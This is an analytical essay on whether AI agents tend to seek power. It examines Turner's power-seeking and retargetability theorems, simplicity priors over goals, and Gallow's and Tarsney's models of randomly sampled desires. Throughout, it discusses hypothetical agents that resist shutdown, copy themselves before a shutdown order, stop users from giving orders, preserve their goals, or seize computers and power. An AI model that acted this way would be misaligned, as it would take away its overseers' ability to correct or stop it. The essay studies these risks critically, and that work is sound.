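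Defenders of description length usually reply that changing the machine changes every object's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. Leike discusses theorems to this effect in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). When the task is to predict a long sequence of data, this difference eventually stops mattering. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a "gruesome" machine on which a string of 0s followed by 1s is simpler than a string of 0s alone. Someone using this machine may at first expect a run of 0s to end, but with enough data will agree with someone using an ordinary machine.

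There is no such long run when someone asks which goal a system probably has before seeing what it does. A constant of 20 bits can then turn odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of one kind of goal into odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. The choice of prior can also have lasting effects when an agent has to act and not just make predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to assign probabilities to every computable environment. The paper constructs two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI doesn't explore enough to discover its mistake, so it can keep the bias forever. Leike's thesis considers ways to define a "natural" machine, such as requiring that some reference machine can simulate it with a short program, and finds that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

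Some languages for describing goals seem more natural than others, and it would be odd to base a forecast on one designed to favour paperclips. If the languages all resemble Python, goals about maximising quantities will be fairly short in all of them, but so will the goal of being off, as long as the state includes a switch. The intuition that simple goals favour power seems to come mostly from thinking about simple goals that are useful. Developers have little reason to train a system whose only goal is to be off. That is a good reason to give such goals little weight, but it depends on what developers want, not on description length.

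### Simple goals and human values

A commenter on Turner's 2021 result suggested comparing power-seeking goals with goals that match human values, instead of with harmless goals in general. Human values are complicated, so even the simplest goal that captures them will be long. Suppose it is 20 bits longer than the simplest goal that doesn't favour power, and swapping that simpler goal's rewards to make it favour power adds 15 bits. Then some power-seeking goal is at least 5 bits shorter than any goal that captures human values, and at least 32 times as probable as the shortest of them. Turner liked the idea but pointed out a gap. The simplest goal is probably a constant reward, and swapping its rewards changes nothing. The commenter agreed that the argument has to start from the simplest goal that isn't indifferent between the two actions.

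With that repair, the comparison is more plausible than the original bound, because it only requires a swap to have a shorter description than human values. It still doesn't establish how probable harmless goals are, and a system can be harmless without sharing human values. Marklund and colleagues make a related assumption in defining catastrophe. They argue that if the world followed a course that was very simple to describe and unrelated to what people want, the result would typically be far worse than never deploying the AI system, because it would undo what people have built. An agent that steered the world into an easily described state would do this kind of damage. But "be switched off" is also easy to describe and unrelated to what people want, and an agent with that goal would leave the world much as it was.

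Learned goals may not be simple. A reader of the post on universal machines objected that everything in a huge training set can affect what a system learns, so the complexity of the learned goal could be comparable to the amount of information in the data. The reader thought it unsafe to assume otherwise when the worry is catastrophe. Thorstad also expects learned goals to be richer, but finds this reassuring. He argues that we can't assume developers would need to hard-code a superintelligent system's goal as a simple instruction, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, which could go badly wrong. Both could be right that learned goals are complex, but a complex goal can contain many good values and still include one that favours power.

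### What a useful theorem would have to prove

Anyone proving a theorem that used simplicity to forecast AI systems' goals would first have to choose a description language and justify the choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* concludes that a result would require a stronger assumption about the universal machine that a training process induces. For example, if a certain kind of neural network computes sine curves easily, they should count as having short descriptions for that network, even if they take many lines of Python.

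Calling a goal simple just because training tends to produce it would be circular, though. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that Occam's razor is a substantive claim only if simplicity is defined independently of likelihood. Otherwise, simpler things are more likely by definition. The theorem would therefore need a measure of simplicity that researchers could apply to a network before training it, and evidence that training favours goals that are simple by that measure. Kolmogorov complexity can't serve as this measure, because no program can compute it for every object.

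The theorem would also have to limit the total weight of goals that favour shutdown or are indifferent to it. Turner's method can't do this, because adding instructions to existing goals only shows that some other goals are not too improbable. The limit would have to hold in complex environments as well as simple ones, and it would have to apply to the goals that remain after developers have trained and tested a system, because a system whose only goal is to be off will fail almost any test of usefulness. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* includes the testing step and identifies conditions under which a system that passes could still cause a catastrophe. It doesn't estimate how likely that is, because the estimate would depend on the choice of universal machine.

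## What happens if goals depend on a few features, or on the agent's own actions?

Turner has conceded that most permutations of a realistic objective are implausible. Developers compute rewards from things they can observe, such as Pac-Man eating dots or a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. Shuffling those rewards among the states usually produces a goal nobody would specify, with a high reward for one arrangement of the cube, a low reward for the next, and no rule connecting them. Turner therefore looked at goals that depend on only a few features of a state. This restriction sometimes weakens the tendency to keep options open and sometimes strengthens it.

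### A map with three shapes

In Turner's example, an agent starts in the middle of a small map, goes either left or right, and can't turn back. It can settle on a blank square or a triangle on the left, or on a blank square, a circle or a star on the right. The agent maximises its average reward, so only the square where it settles matters.

If every square has its own reward, the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left for half the permutations of any reward function. The guarantee depends on how many whole copies of the left side fit into the right side, and the left's two squares fit into the right's three only once. The true share is a little higher. If all five rewards differ, the highest is on the right in three-fifths of the permutations.

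Suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. The goal then consists of three weights, one each for the triangle, the circle and the star, and a blank square is always worth 0. The weights 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the shapes in six ways. The agent goes left in the two where the triangle gets the 3, and right in the other four, which are two-thirds of the permutations. No other choice of weights gives the right side a worse result. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, which it can find on either side.

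The guarantee rises from a half to two-thirds because the blank squares no longer count as separate options. Other features lower it. If a goal can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, it has two weights, and swapping them turns a goal that favours survival into one that favours death. The odds that a goal favours survival are then even, whereas they might have been 1,000 to 1 if each of a thousand ways of being alive had its own reward.

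Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, analyse a larger case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps, and any screen can have any reward. An agent that leaves the first room can reach many more screens than one that stays, and goals that favour leaving outnumber goals that favour staying by about the same ratio. In his thesis, Turner lets the reward depend only on how many of each item the agent is carrying, and the guaranteed ratio drops to three to one. Roughly speaking, a key is the only item within reach in the first room, so each goal that favours staying can be turned into three that favour leaving by swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the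 amulet.

This partly answers the question from Thorstad's Dreamland of what counts as one option. If a goal depends on a few features, states that share those features count as one option. But someone still has to specify which features an AI system's goal depends on, and the alive-or-dead example shows that the odds can change enormously depending on which features those are.

### Which swaps stay within the plausible goals?

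For some features the theorem gives no result. Suppose the reward at a point (x, y) is ax + by, where a and b are the weights. The agent starts at (0, 0). Going left gives it a choice between (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right gives it a choice between (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the agent gets 2 at (−1, −1) and a negative reward at both points on the right, so it goes left, and swapping the weights changes nothing. Any two negative weights also send it left in either order, and any two positive weights send it right. The theorem requires the right side to contain a copy of the left with the coordinates permuted, but exchanging x and y can't turn negative coordinates into positive ones.

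Someone could still give the two sides equal odds by treating the weights as equally likely to be negative or positive, but that is an assumption about where the weights come from.

Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem makes the requirement explicit. For every goal in a set of plausible goals that makes the agent close off its options, there must be a swap that turns it into a goal that makes the agent keep them open, and the new goal must also be in the set. In mathematical terms, the set is closed under such swaps. If n different swaps work for each goal, and no two of them ever produce the same result, then among the plausible permutations of any goal, those that favour keeping options open outnumber those that favour closing them by at least n to 1.

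If developers might reward the agent for reaching any one of the three shapes on the map, swapping the shapes in one plausible goal gives another plausible goal, and the odds are two to one in favour of going right. If developers would only ever reward triangles, the swapped goals are no longer plausible, and every plausible goal favours going left.

Adding a plausible goal that favours keeping options may supply a missing partner, but adding one that favours closing them creates the need for another partner, so showing that developers can specify a wide variety of objectives isn't enough to establish the closure condition. Turner thinks methods of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the condition to hold in the situations that matter. He may be right, but nobody has listed the plausible goals for a realistic system and checked. The theorem also counts each plausible goal once,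 however likely it is, so it doesn't affect the earlier example of a designer who usually gets the intended goal. Still, Thorstad finds no account of training in the original model, and the set of plausible goals is one place where the mathematics could include it.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

In Turner's examples from modern video games, what the agent learns depends on the signs of the weights in its reward. Suppose developers train an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II against an opponent whose policy never changes. At the end of each game, the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds. If every weight is zero, training has no effect, and the agent's initial random play soon loses. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and collect no more, after which winning or losing makes no difference to its reward. If any weight is positive,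 it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires surviving. Shuffling the weights still leaves at least one positive, so every permutation of such a goal favours gathering resources.

The Minecraft case is similar. The reward depends on how much iron ore and coal are in chests near the starting point after two days of game time. If either has a positive weight, an agent that learns well enough will tend to stay alive and fill the chests. If both weights are negative, it learns little beyond leaving the chests empty.

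Turner admitted that people could have reached the conclusions of this analysis without the theory. But the analysis does identify the property that matters, which is whether the agent wants more of something, as in the earlier paperclip example. An agent having that kind of goal is a better reason to worry about power-seeking than a count of all possible goals.

However, negative weights are not a general safeguard. A reader pointed out that an agent trying to end the game with as few resources as possible might start with many. Its best plan could then be to cripple the opponent first and spend everything without interference. Turner agreed that some games would create this incentive, but said he was describing standard StarCraft II, where the agent starts with few resources and can quickly get rid of them.

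### Goals about the whole course of events

The goals discussed so far assign rewards to states. A utility function can also assign a value to a history, meaning everything the agent sees, or everything it sees and does, from start to finish. Turner found that including the agent's actions in the history makes a very large difference.

In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it loses control, and nothing it does later affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control. The table compares these two first actions for an image with four pixels.

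| What the goal can depend on | Possible outcomes after losing control | Possible outcomes after keeping control | Odds in favour of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the agent has control | 1 | At most 16 | At most 16 to 1 |
| Every image the agent sees | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 |
| Every image and every action | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Even |

The number 4⁴⁹ comes from 49 remaining steps with four choices at each. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the odds in the second row are 10¹⁹⁶ to 1.

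In the third row, the agent can keep choosing pixels after it has lost control. These choices don't affect the image, but each sequence of choices is a different history, and a goal can assign each history a different value. Each history that begins with flipping pixel 1 therefore has a partner that begins with flipping pixel 2. Swapping the values within every pair turns each goal that favours losing control into one that favours keeping it, and vice versa, so there are equally many of both. The same holds for any other pair of first actions. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like random twitching.

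This result is closely related to an older objection about utility functions. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent does best if it gives consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximises the expected sum. Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't restrict behaviour, because any policy maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 when it doesn't. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches, but argues that coherence arguments do push agents towards having goals. The objection alone doesn't undermine Turner's theorems, which already allow that some goals favour shutdown. The third row of the table is a bigger problem for the theorems, because there as many goals favour shutdown as favour avoiding it.

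The tendency returns when goals have to ignore actions, because of the closure condition. After losing control, the agent sees the same images whatever it does, so a goal that ignores actions must give all 4⁴⁹ of those histories the same value. The swap that balanced the third row would usually give those histories different values, so the resulting goal would no longer ignore actions. The remaining swaps exchange the one sequence of images without control for one of the many sequences with control, so they favour keeping control.

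Allowing an agent's utility function to depend on its actions, which one reader raised as a possible solution, would not be enough to solve the problem. Some functions of images and actions depend only on the images, and an agent with one of these would have as much reason to keep control as before. These functions are a tiny share of the total if every function is counted equally, but they include most of the things people would ask an agent to achieve.

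Beal and Smith, two computer chess researchers, ran an experiment that shows how strong the tendency can be when random values apply to outcomes. A chess program normally looks several moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. Their program used random numbers instead of estimates, yet versions that searched more deeply consistently beat versions that searched less deeply. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme number, so the deeper versions tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more mobility, which is an advantage in chess. Searching only one move ahead does not have this effect, because each move leads to a single position with a single random value. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works outside toy examples, though the researchers chose to use random values and the program did not learn them.

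### What if no two paths lead to the same state?

The same difficulty can arise for goals about states, if the states are detailed enough. If every state has the same number of possible successors and no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, the environment is a tree with constant branching. The tree ahead of the agent has the same shape from every state. With IID rewards, the best attainable future therefore has the same average value everywhere, so all states have equal POWER.

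Ofer, the commenter who had suggested weighting goals by their likelihood, argued that complex environments are often like this. If the state records the position of every atom, each action may leave permanent traces, so that two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. Adding a log of the agent's actions to the state also turns any environment into such a tree. Ofer found it hard to believe that a log that affects nothing could make instrumental convergence disappear. A sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays might still do best by seizing control of computers so that nobody could interfere with the payments.

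Turner accepted that POWER would be equal everywhere and that most goals over the enlarged states would favour no particular action. He replied that the chatbot's reward is a single goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. He also explained why the log is less damaging than it seems. If the rewards were IID before anyone added the log, they do not depend on the log when carried over to the enlarged environment, so they are no longer IID there. The agent's best actions stay the same, and just as many of these goals favour avoiding shutdown as before.

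Turner added that real recordings don't work like the log. A security camera can't record the choices of a destroyed robot, so destruction still removes the robot's future options. Ofer replied with the example of a robot shut in a box. It can't affect anything outside, which for most purposes is equivalent to being destroyed, but its movements inside the box still produce different states.

Turner's reply about the log seems right. The box is harder to dismiss because it is a physical version of Dreamland. As with Dreamland, the best reply is that agents' goals will mostly concern things outside the box. Turner wrote that the goals people might want to give an agent are very structured, and that instrumental convergence should therefore still appear in practice.

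He also rejected the idea that modellers can freely choose the number of states. A Pac-Man program receives screens from the game, so the way its developers encoded the game determines whether "game over" is one state or millions. This argument works for Pac-Man, but a robot's camera can produce an enormous number of images, and the robot's goal will probably ignore most of the differences between them. We can work out from the encoding which goals the robot could have, but not which differences its actual goal responds to.

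### Keeping promises and deferring to a user

Some goals are about how an agent acts, such as keeping its promises or doing what its user asks. These goals depend on the agent's own actions, so the tendency to keep control need not apply to them. But even if agents are equally likely to keep or give up control across all action-dependent goals, that doesn't guarantee that a particular goal is safe. Small differences in how such a goal works can change whether the agent keeps control.

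Suppose an agent gets 1 for every order it obeys, and its user orders it to shut down. Obeying gives it a total of 1 from then on, while refusing and then obeying 100 further orders gives it 100. This reward makes obedience a quantity to accumulate, so the agent does best to stay on. Now suppose it instead gets −1 for every order it disobeys and 0 otherwise. It then does better to shut down, which gives it 0, than to refuse, which gives it −1. But it could also avoid all future penalties by preventing the user from giving orders, much as the StarCraft agent might cripple its opponent before throwing away its resources. An agent that only checks whether its next action complies with the current order, without adding up the consequences, has no reason to refuse shutdown so that it can obey more orders later, or to prevent the user from giving orders.

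Promises work the same way. An agent that wants to keep as many promises as possible has a reason to make many easy ones and to stay in operation long enough to keep them, but an agent that just won't take an action that breaks a promise has no such reason.

Turner and Tadepalli make a related distinction between goals about actions and goals about outcomes, using the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five actions. If the agent chooses the action with the highest reward attached to it, goals that favour one of the other four actions outnumber goals that favour going down by at least four to one. If every action except going down is fatal, an agent that chooses this way will tend to die, while most goals about outcomes favour going down and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli consider decision-making less concerning, but also less useful in practice, if developers can redirect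 it only among actions.

The loss of usefulness matters because people usually want a result from an agent, such as a working program or a cheaper flight. If developers combine a goal like this with a rule about conduct, the agent still has a reason to keep running, and the rule excludes only the methods it covers. For example, a rule against disobeying a shutdown order might not stop the agent from making copies of itself before the order arrives. The rule also protects less if the agent weighs breaking it against what it could gain.

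Knowing which reward functions developers can write doesn't tell us whether training produces agents that follow rules in this way. In a discussion of Turner's work, one critic raised the hypothetical that neural networks might be very good at producing deontological agents, which act on rules about conduct, and very bad at producing agents that choose actions by their consequences. If so, even a reward for gathering ore could produce an agent with no goal about how much ore there is.

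## What do philosophers' models of randomly drawn desires show?

The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have studied instrumental convergence without using Turner's orbits. Each puts a probability distribution directly on an agent's desires and works out what a rational agent would choose. Gallow's agent can care about its own actions, while Tarsney's cares only about final outcomes, which explains much of their disagreement.

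### How Gallow draws the desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. A "world" is a complete history, and each world has a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each world.

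Gallow calls the agent's desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions. Every world's number has the same mean. Each number is as likely to fall a given amount above that mean as the same amount below it. And learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes others. Some results also require every number to come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

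A world includes the agent's choices, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Gallow thinks a realistic model needs this because an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms. A model that left out the agent's choices would rule out this preference in advance.

Under these conditions, if two acts have different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With n acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, and at most a 1/2 chance because it has only an even chance of beating any one alternative. With three acts, each one's chance is therefore between 25% and 50%.

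Within those limits, an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be chosen. Averaging over several worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the mean, so a gamble is less often the best or the worst act. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others are fair coin tosses, each between two worlds of its own. With normally distributed desires, the agent chooses the certain act 37% of the time and each coin toss 32% of the time. Discussing an online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow stressed that "bias" means only a probability above an equal share, which here is a third.

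### Taking a prize or waiting

The bias towards keeping options open can be much larger. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, a to e, and the agent has to take e if it gets that far.

There are five complete plans, one for each prize. If the desires come from the same normal distribution, each plan has a one-in-five chance of being the best. Only one plan takes a prize on the first day, so the agent waits with probability 80%. With a hundred prizes, the probability rises to 99%.

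Gallow considers two ways of making such decisions. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best first step given those choices. In this game they make the same choice, because both compare prize a with the best of the other four.

A similar calculation favours preserving desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that would make it choose a. Three worlds are possible: it keeps its desires and takes a, keeps them and takes b, or changes them and takes a. If each is equally likely to be the best, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation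 applies to agents that judge a change by the desires they have before it.

These figures depend on how many different histories follow each choice, as in Turner's example of goals that depend on actions. If the agent could make any of four pointless gestures after taking prize a, each choice would lead to four possible worlds, and the probability of waiting would fall to one half.

### Does keeping options open threaten people?

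Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately.

With at most two rounds, the agent has three plans: stop at once, play once, or play twice. If it were equally likely to choose each plan, it would play the first round 67% of the time. With normally distributed desires over the possible histories, it plays the first round 64% of the time, because the plans that involve roulette leave more to chance. The bias towards more choices is stronger here than the opposing bias towards leaving less to chance.

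Disempowering humans could also reduce the number of decisions an agent faces. Other people force decisions on an agent, so it might face fewer in a future without them. Thorstad uses this point against the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which might leave more to chance than the alternatives. People might try to change the agent's desires, but they might also help to satisfy them.

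Gallow doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. The model assigns probabilities to desires but not to the decisions a superintelligent agent would face. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome.

One reader of the draft objected that we can infer little about *kinds* of plan from even odds between two particular plans. An agent might have a million steps in which it can either keep making small changes to the world or improve its technology first and then make larger ones. Any plan that starts with technology may be no more likely to beat a given rival than to lose to it, yet almost all the best plans may start that way. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had said that power-seeking plans gain from being more numerous but lose from being less predictable, and had no idea which effect would be larger.

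The reader's distinction seems right, and it makes a small bias less reassuring. If an agent has a billion equally likely plans and 900 million of them involve disempowering people, it will probably disempower people, even though each individual plan is extremely improbable.

Other readers objected that Gallow treats the values of similar worlds as independent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Suppose small changes can produce ten worlds and large changes can produce ten others. If all twenty values are independent and identically distributed, each group is equally likely to contain the best world. If the first ten worlds are so similar that the agent values them identically, they count as one, and the odds are ten to one that the best world requires large changes. Assuming independence therefore leaves out one of the main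 reasons to want resources, which is that they make very different outcomes possible.

### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney's conditions for representing an observer's ignorance, such as giving every permutation of a goal the same probability, allow the values of different outcomes to be correlated.

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a decision tree to a final outcome and maximises expected utility over the possible final outcomes. Each option gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An option gives more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

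| What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction | With probability 1 |
| A copy of every lottery the other offers, with outcomes swapped, and more | At least half the time |
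| The same kind of copy, with room to shift a little probability in any direction | More than half the time, but not always |

He calls a form of power weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution over desires that meets his conditions.

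Extra options don't always make a choice more popular. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power in the third sense, because it offers the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus a second lottery. But an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and there is an even chance of that. The second lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

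Gallow objected that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up makes power valuable by definition, and that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his first two results are elementary but still informative. An agent that is certain to prefer an option will also accept some small risk to get it. With a little idealisation, the results also cover survival. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which gives it the same lottery as being destroyed, and it can usually do other things too. The same is true of free information, which the agent can always ignore.

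### Options that power does not rank

In practice, an option rarely includes everything the alternatives offer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can be even weakly convergent, because the right ranking sometimes depends on what kind of goal the agent has.

Four outcomes are enough to illustrate his proof. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the remaining three at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth does better by ruling out the fourth, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest does better with the second option, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. A distribution over desires can treat all four outcomes alike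 and still make either pattern almost certain. To predict the agent's choice, an observer therefore has to know whether it is easy or hard to please, but not which outcomes it likes.

This problem mostly disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than that, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

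Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and expects 0.6 if it leaves things as they are. A successful bid for power would give it a 99% chance of its best outcome, and a failed bid would lead to its worst. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above about 61%. If success were worth only 0.7, because powerful rivals remained, the threshold would be about 86%. If the agent already expected 0.95 without a bid, the threshold would be about 96%, even if success brought near-absolute power. This is why Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less about agents in a world of many competing powers.

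Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, they must at least partly compete for power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power and still care somewhat about people elsewhere. They say the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

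### Why the two models disagree

Tarsney's and Gallow's models treat survival differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent that survives and does nothing gets the same lottery over outcomes as one that is destroyed, so survival can't be worse than destruction unless the agent has to give something up to survive. Gallow's model treats the two as different worlds, and the agent may prefer either.

If Tarsney's outcomes also recorded the agent's choices, no option could include another's lotteries, and only the third of his four forms of power could ever favour one option over another. That form guarantees no more than even odds. Absolute power would also be impossible, because an agent that had seized power could no longer bring about a history in which it hadn't.

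Tarsney leaves preferences about actions for later work, but suggests that an observer who knows nothing should consider an aversion to power-seeking as likely as an attraction to it. Even so, agents with such preferences might choose power more often than not. Gallow's agents choose power more often than not when more histories follow from the powerful option.

Most agents probably fall between the two models. An agent may care how it gets a result, but it would be strange if how much it likes a prize were unrelated to how much it would like the same prize a day later. The more its values depend on results, the closer it is to Tarsney's model.

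When one commenter on Gallow's draft doubted that its models matched reality, Gallow replied that their distribution over goals was the most natural one to choose and was meant to be charitable to the thesis, and asked what a better one would be. Another critic later argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training produces. Tarsney gives no argument that real systems' goals resemble randomly generated ones.

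### Do small biases add up?

Suppose an agent faces 20 choices and has a 55% chance of taking the more powerful option at each, independently of the others. The probability that it takes that option all 20 times is about one in 156,000. That is almost seven times as likely as getting 20 heads in 20 fair coin tosses, but a plan that requires the more powerful option at every step is still very unlikely to succeed.

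If power is instead a running total, small biases add up. Across 1,000 such choices, there is about a 99.9% chance that the agent takes the more powerful option more than half the time.

Both calculations assume independent choices, but an agent's choices all come from the same desires. If one feature of those desires determines every choice, 55% of agents will seek power every time and the other 45% never will. The probability of completing the plan is then 55%, whether it has 20 steps or 1,000.

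Gallow's prize game shows another way a bias can fail to build up. With five prizes, an agent that is still playing waits with probability 80% on the first day, 75% on the second, 67% on the third and 50% on the fourth. Waiting is always at least as likely as stopping, yet the agent reaches the last prize only a fifth of the time, because it keeps its options open in order to use one of them. The first day's 80% also already accounts for the later days, so multiplying it by further biases to predict the first choice would count those days twice.

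A long series of choices may not be needed, however. If a single early choice can secure nearly absolute power, that choice matters far more than any later bias. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

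## Do the theorems reach agents that have been trained?

Gallow's and Tarsney's agents always choose whatever best satisfies their desires, and the agents in the original power-seeking theorems always follow an optimal policy. Trained systems don't choose this well, because they overlook options they never tried in training and rely on habits that worked well enough to earn reward. One extension of the theorems therefore drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Trained systems' goals, if they have any, also come from training rather than a random draw from all possible goals, so another extension counts only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

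### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. They consider a decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and look at how the probability of each outcome changes with the setting. Suppose the outcomes fall into two groups, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

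They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three endings: the ghost kills the player, or the player escapes and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that picks the most valuable ending dies in the two arrangements where being killed by the ghost is worth 10. In both, swapping that 10 with the value of either fruit makes the agent survive.

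The pairing argument from the earlier theorems also applies here. If n separate swaps of this kind meet the same conditions as before, then in each orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. In the small Pac-Man game, n is 2, and the agent survives in four of the six arrangements.

This proof doesn't require the agent to pick the best outcome. The table gives the probability of survival for five ways of choosing an ending. Each column covers two of the six arrangements.

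| How the agent picks an ending | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The lowest value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At random, but each extra point makes an ending about 2.7 times as likely | 0.007 | 0.993 | Over 0.999 |
| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At random, ignoring the values | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The agent that accepts any ending worth at least 3 is often indifferent between dying and surviving, but it never favours dying, so the theorem holds for it too. Turner and Tadepalli also cover agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and agents that choose at random from the top fraction of their options. More generally, the result applies to any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

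The result also applies to a simple kind of learning. Suppose an agent has five actions with fixed rewards and 100 trials to learn which is best. On each trial it repeats the best action it has found so far, except that with probability 10% it tries one of the other four. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. Although this learner sometimes ends up with the wrong action, Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same four-to-one majority holds for it as for agents that always take the highest-reward action.

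This generality makes the result less informative about goals. An agent that seeks the worst ending survives in as many arrangements as one that seeks the best, and an agent that ignores the values survives two times in three. Agents tend to survive because two of the three endings require it, whatever the agent is trying to do. Retargetability removes the assumption of optimality but does not solve the Dreamland problem.

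### Learning to leave the first room

The proofs cover simple procedures, and Turner and Tadepalli offer a less formal argument for modern reinforcement learning. They return to Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the agent is carrying at the end, and compare algorithms that differ in how well they explore.

DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of weights for the items makes it leave, so swapping the weights can't retarget it away from the room. The paper next considers an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If every item has a different positive weight and the agent stays in the first room, the key there must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights then sends the agent out to fetch the sword. (The agent could also finish with both the key and the sword, so an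 algorithm that found the best inventory would leave for any positive weights. The swap matters only for an algorithm that settles for one item.) Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly, can probably reach most of the level, so the paper predicts that its behaviour will be even easier to redirect.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these cases that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. An algorithm is impressive partly because developers can use it to get many different results. For example, any reasonable algorithm should learn to stand still if the opening state of a game has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. If developers swap the rewards of the opening state and the end of the game, the agent has to complete the game to earn the reward, and most algorithms at the time couldn't learn to do that.

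A second speculation is that a highly capable agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different reward functions would presumably train different internal goals into it. If so, according to this argument, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

The first speculation is fairly convincing, because an algorithm that can't find an outcome can't learn to pursue it. It also means that weak agents' failure to seek power is poor evidence about strong ones. But the argument rests on what each algorithm can reach, not on an experiment in which researchers swapped the rewards, retrained the agents and compared the results. The second speculation is about how training shapes goals, and retargetability alone doesn't establish it.

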